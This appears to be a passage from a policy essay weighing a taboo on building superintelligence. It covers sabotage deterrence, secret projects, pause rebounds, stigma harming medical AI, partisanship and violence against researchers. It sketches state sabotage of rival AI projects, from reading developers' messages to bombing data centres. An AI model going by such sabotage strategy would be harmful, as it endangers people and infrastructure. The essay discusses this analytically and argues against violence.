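Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would therefore keep developing AI itself.

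Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain governments instead. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it, so the state has a reason to disable the project before it is finished. Its spies could begin by reading the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers could then quietly sabotage the training, and if that failed, the state could openly attack the cooling and power systems or even bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

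Sabotage by a rival could help a weak taboo hold. In the worked example, a rival that could stop half of all projects before completion would halve both the expected prize and the expected danger. At a 10 percent risk, this would lower the stigma needed to deter a lone builder from 50 to 25.

Rendall and colleagues are not sure it would work. Cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. A government might take that risk if it saw that the rival's AI was improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But such clear evidence could come too late.

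Sabotage could also damage a taboo. Bombing made Iran less willing to cooperate with nuclear inspectors, and a government whose data centre had just been sabotaged would probably feel more wronged than ashamed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage would instead push governments to accept inspections, so that nobody attacked an ordinary data centre by mistake. But inspectors would still need a way to decide which projects count as dangerous.

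### Secret projects and careless builders

A taboo might lead developers to work in secret. The Soviet Union ran Biopreparat in secret after promising to give up germ weapons, and a government that expected disgrace for building superintelligence would have the same reason to conceal it. In the worked example, if outsiders discovered only half of all projects, the penalty from disgrace would have to be 100 to deter as well as a certain penalty of 50. A hidden project would also have no outside evaluators and fewer people free to object.

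A large project would be hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. A race also encourages secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues note, so research would not stay open without a taboo. Rendall and colleagues worry more about the long run, when better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A taboo would then have to rely much more on people willing to report their colleagues.

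Shame may also restrain careful projects more than careless ones. When any one of many groups can take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious group decides for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level general AI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If the careful developers stopped, one of the others might eventually finish first.

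But most of those projects never had the money or chips to compete with the leading companies. A careless company also depends on chipmakers, investors, customers and employees, some of whom may care about its reputation even if its founder doesn't. Stigma therefore has some influence over private companies, but much less over a government that can pay for its own project and order people to work on it.

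### Sudden jumps when restraint ends

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Soviet scientists prepared for more tests during the pause, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a rapid series of them. Within two months it had set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose companies stopped training larger models for three years while the world's computing power doubled each year. The first company to resume could use eight times as much computing power as before. It would skip the intermediate models in which researchers might have noticed a problem, and its rivals would hurry to catch up.

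Scher and colleagues propose controls on chips and research as well as on training, which would reduce the jump. Pacing would avoid it, because companies would keep taking small steps. The three years would not necessarily be wasted if researchers spent them learning how to control the models they already had. The collapse of the first pause in nuclear testing did not end restraint, since the same three governments signed the ban on above-ground testing less than two years later.

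### Medicines that arrive late

A stigma against a dangerous technology can spread to useful ones that resemble it. In 2000 scientists announced Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court there withdrew the permit in 2024 after environmental groups and farmers sued. Early versions had technical problems, so hostility to genetically modified food explains only part of the delay. Still, a campaign that taught people to fear advanced AI could make hospitals and regulators reluctant to accept AI systems that people can easily control.

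The taboo on poison gas did less damage to medicine. In the 1940s doctors turned nitrogen mustard, a close relative of mustard gas, into one of the first chemotherapy drugs, and the chemical weapons treaty still allows its medical use. People could tell a drug from a gas shell, but they would find it harder to tell a very capable medical model from an early stage of superintelligence, especially if the same company made both.

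Even under a precise taboo, more people would die if weaker systems took longer to find the same cures. The taboo's supporters would be more convincing if they admitted this.

### When one party owns the cause

American climate politics is a discouraging precedent for a taboo against uncontrollable superintelligence. In 2008 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican former speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. By 2011 Gingrich was running for president and called the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in recent years. Concern about the climate had become a mark of party loyalty, so a Republican could gain by rejecting it.

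The same could happen to superintelligence. The best-known American bill to ban it came from two progressives, and Trump has used the word "hoax" about both climate change and AI. If one party adopted the taboo, the other might treat building superintelligence as patriotic. A president from that party could then reverse any restraint, so China would have little reason to rely on American promises.

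Opposition to superintelligence has so far come from an unusually wide political range, including both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Trump's change of tone suggests that he has not committed to one position. Campaigners could help keep the opposition bipartisan by letting conservatives make the case to conservatives, though a presidential election would pressure the two parties to disagree.

### Threats and violence

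Calling people's work monstrous can encourage someone to attack them. Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy industrial society, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 and badly injured the computer scientist David Gelernter. In 2009 an anti-abortion activist murdered George Tiller, a doctor in Kansas, and Tiller's clinic closed for good. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after a reported threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence.

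Governments can be more dangerous to scientists than activists are. Israeli attacks in June 2025 killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. If the United States or China came to see a rival's superintelligence project as both abhorrent and a threat to its own survival, the researchers working on it might become targets too.

A movement can condemn an activity without encouraging attacks on people, as most campaigners against nuclear weapons and tobacco have done. It also has practical reasons to stay peaceful. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Those campaigns mostly opposed governments or occupying armies, so the figure may not apply to AI. But an attack on a laboratory would make victims of its employees and leave them less willing to listen to critics.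 Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence by directing their anger at projects and the executives who approve them, and by publicly rejecting anyone who threatens violence.
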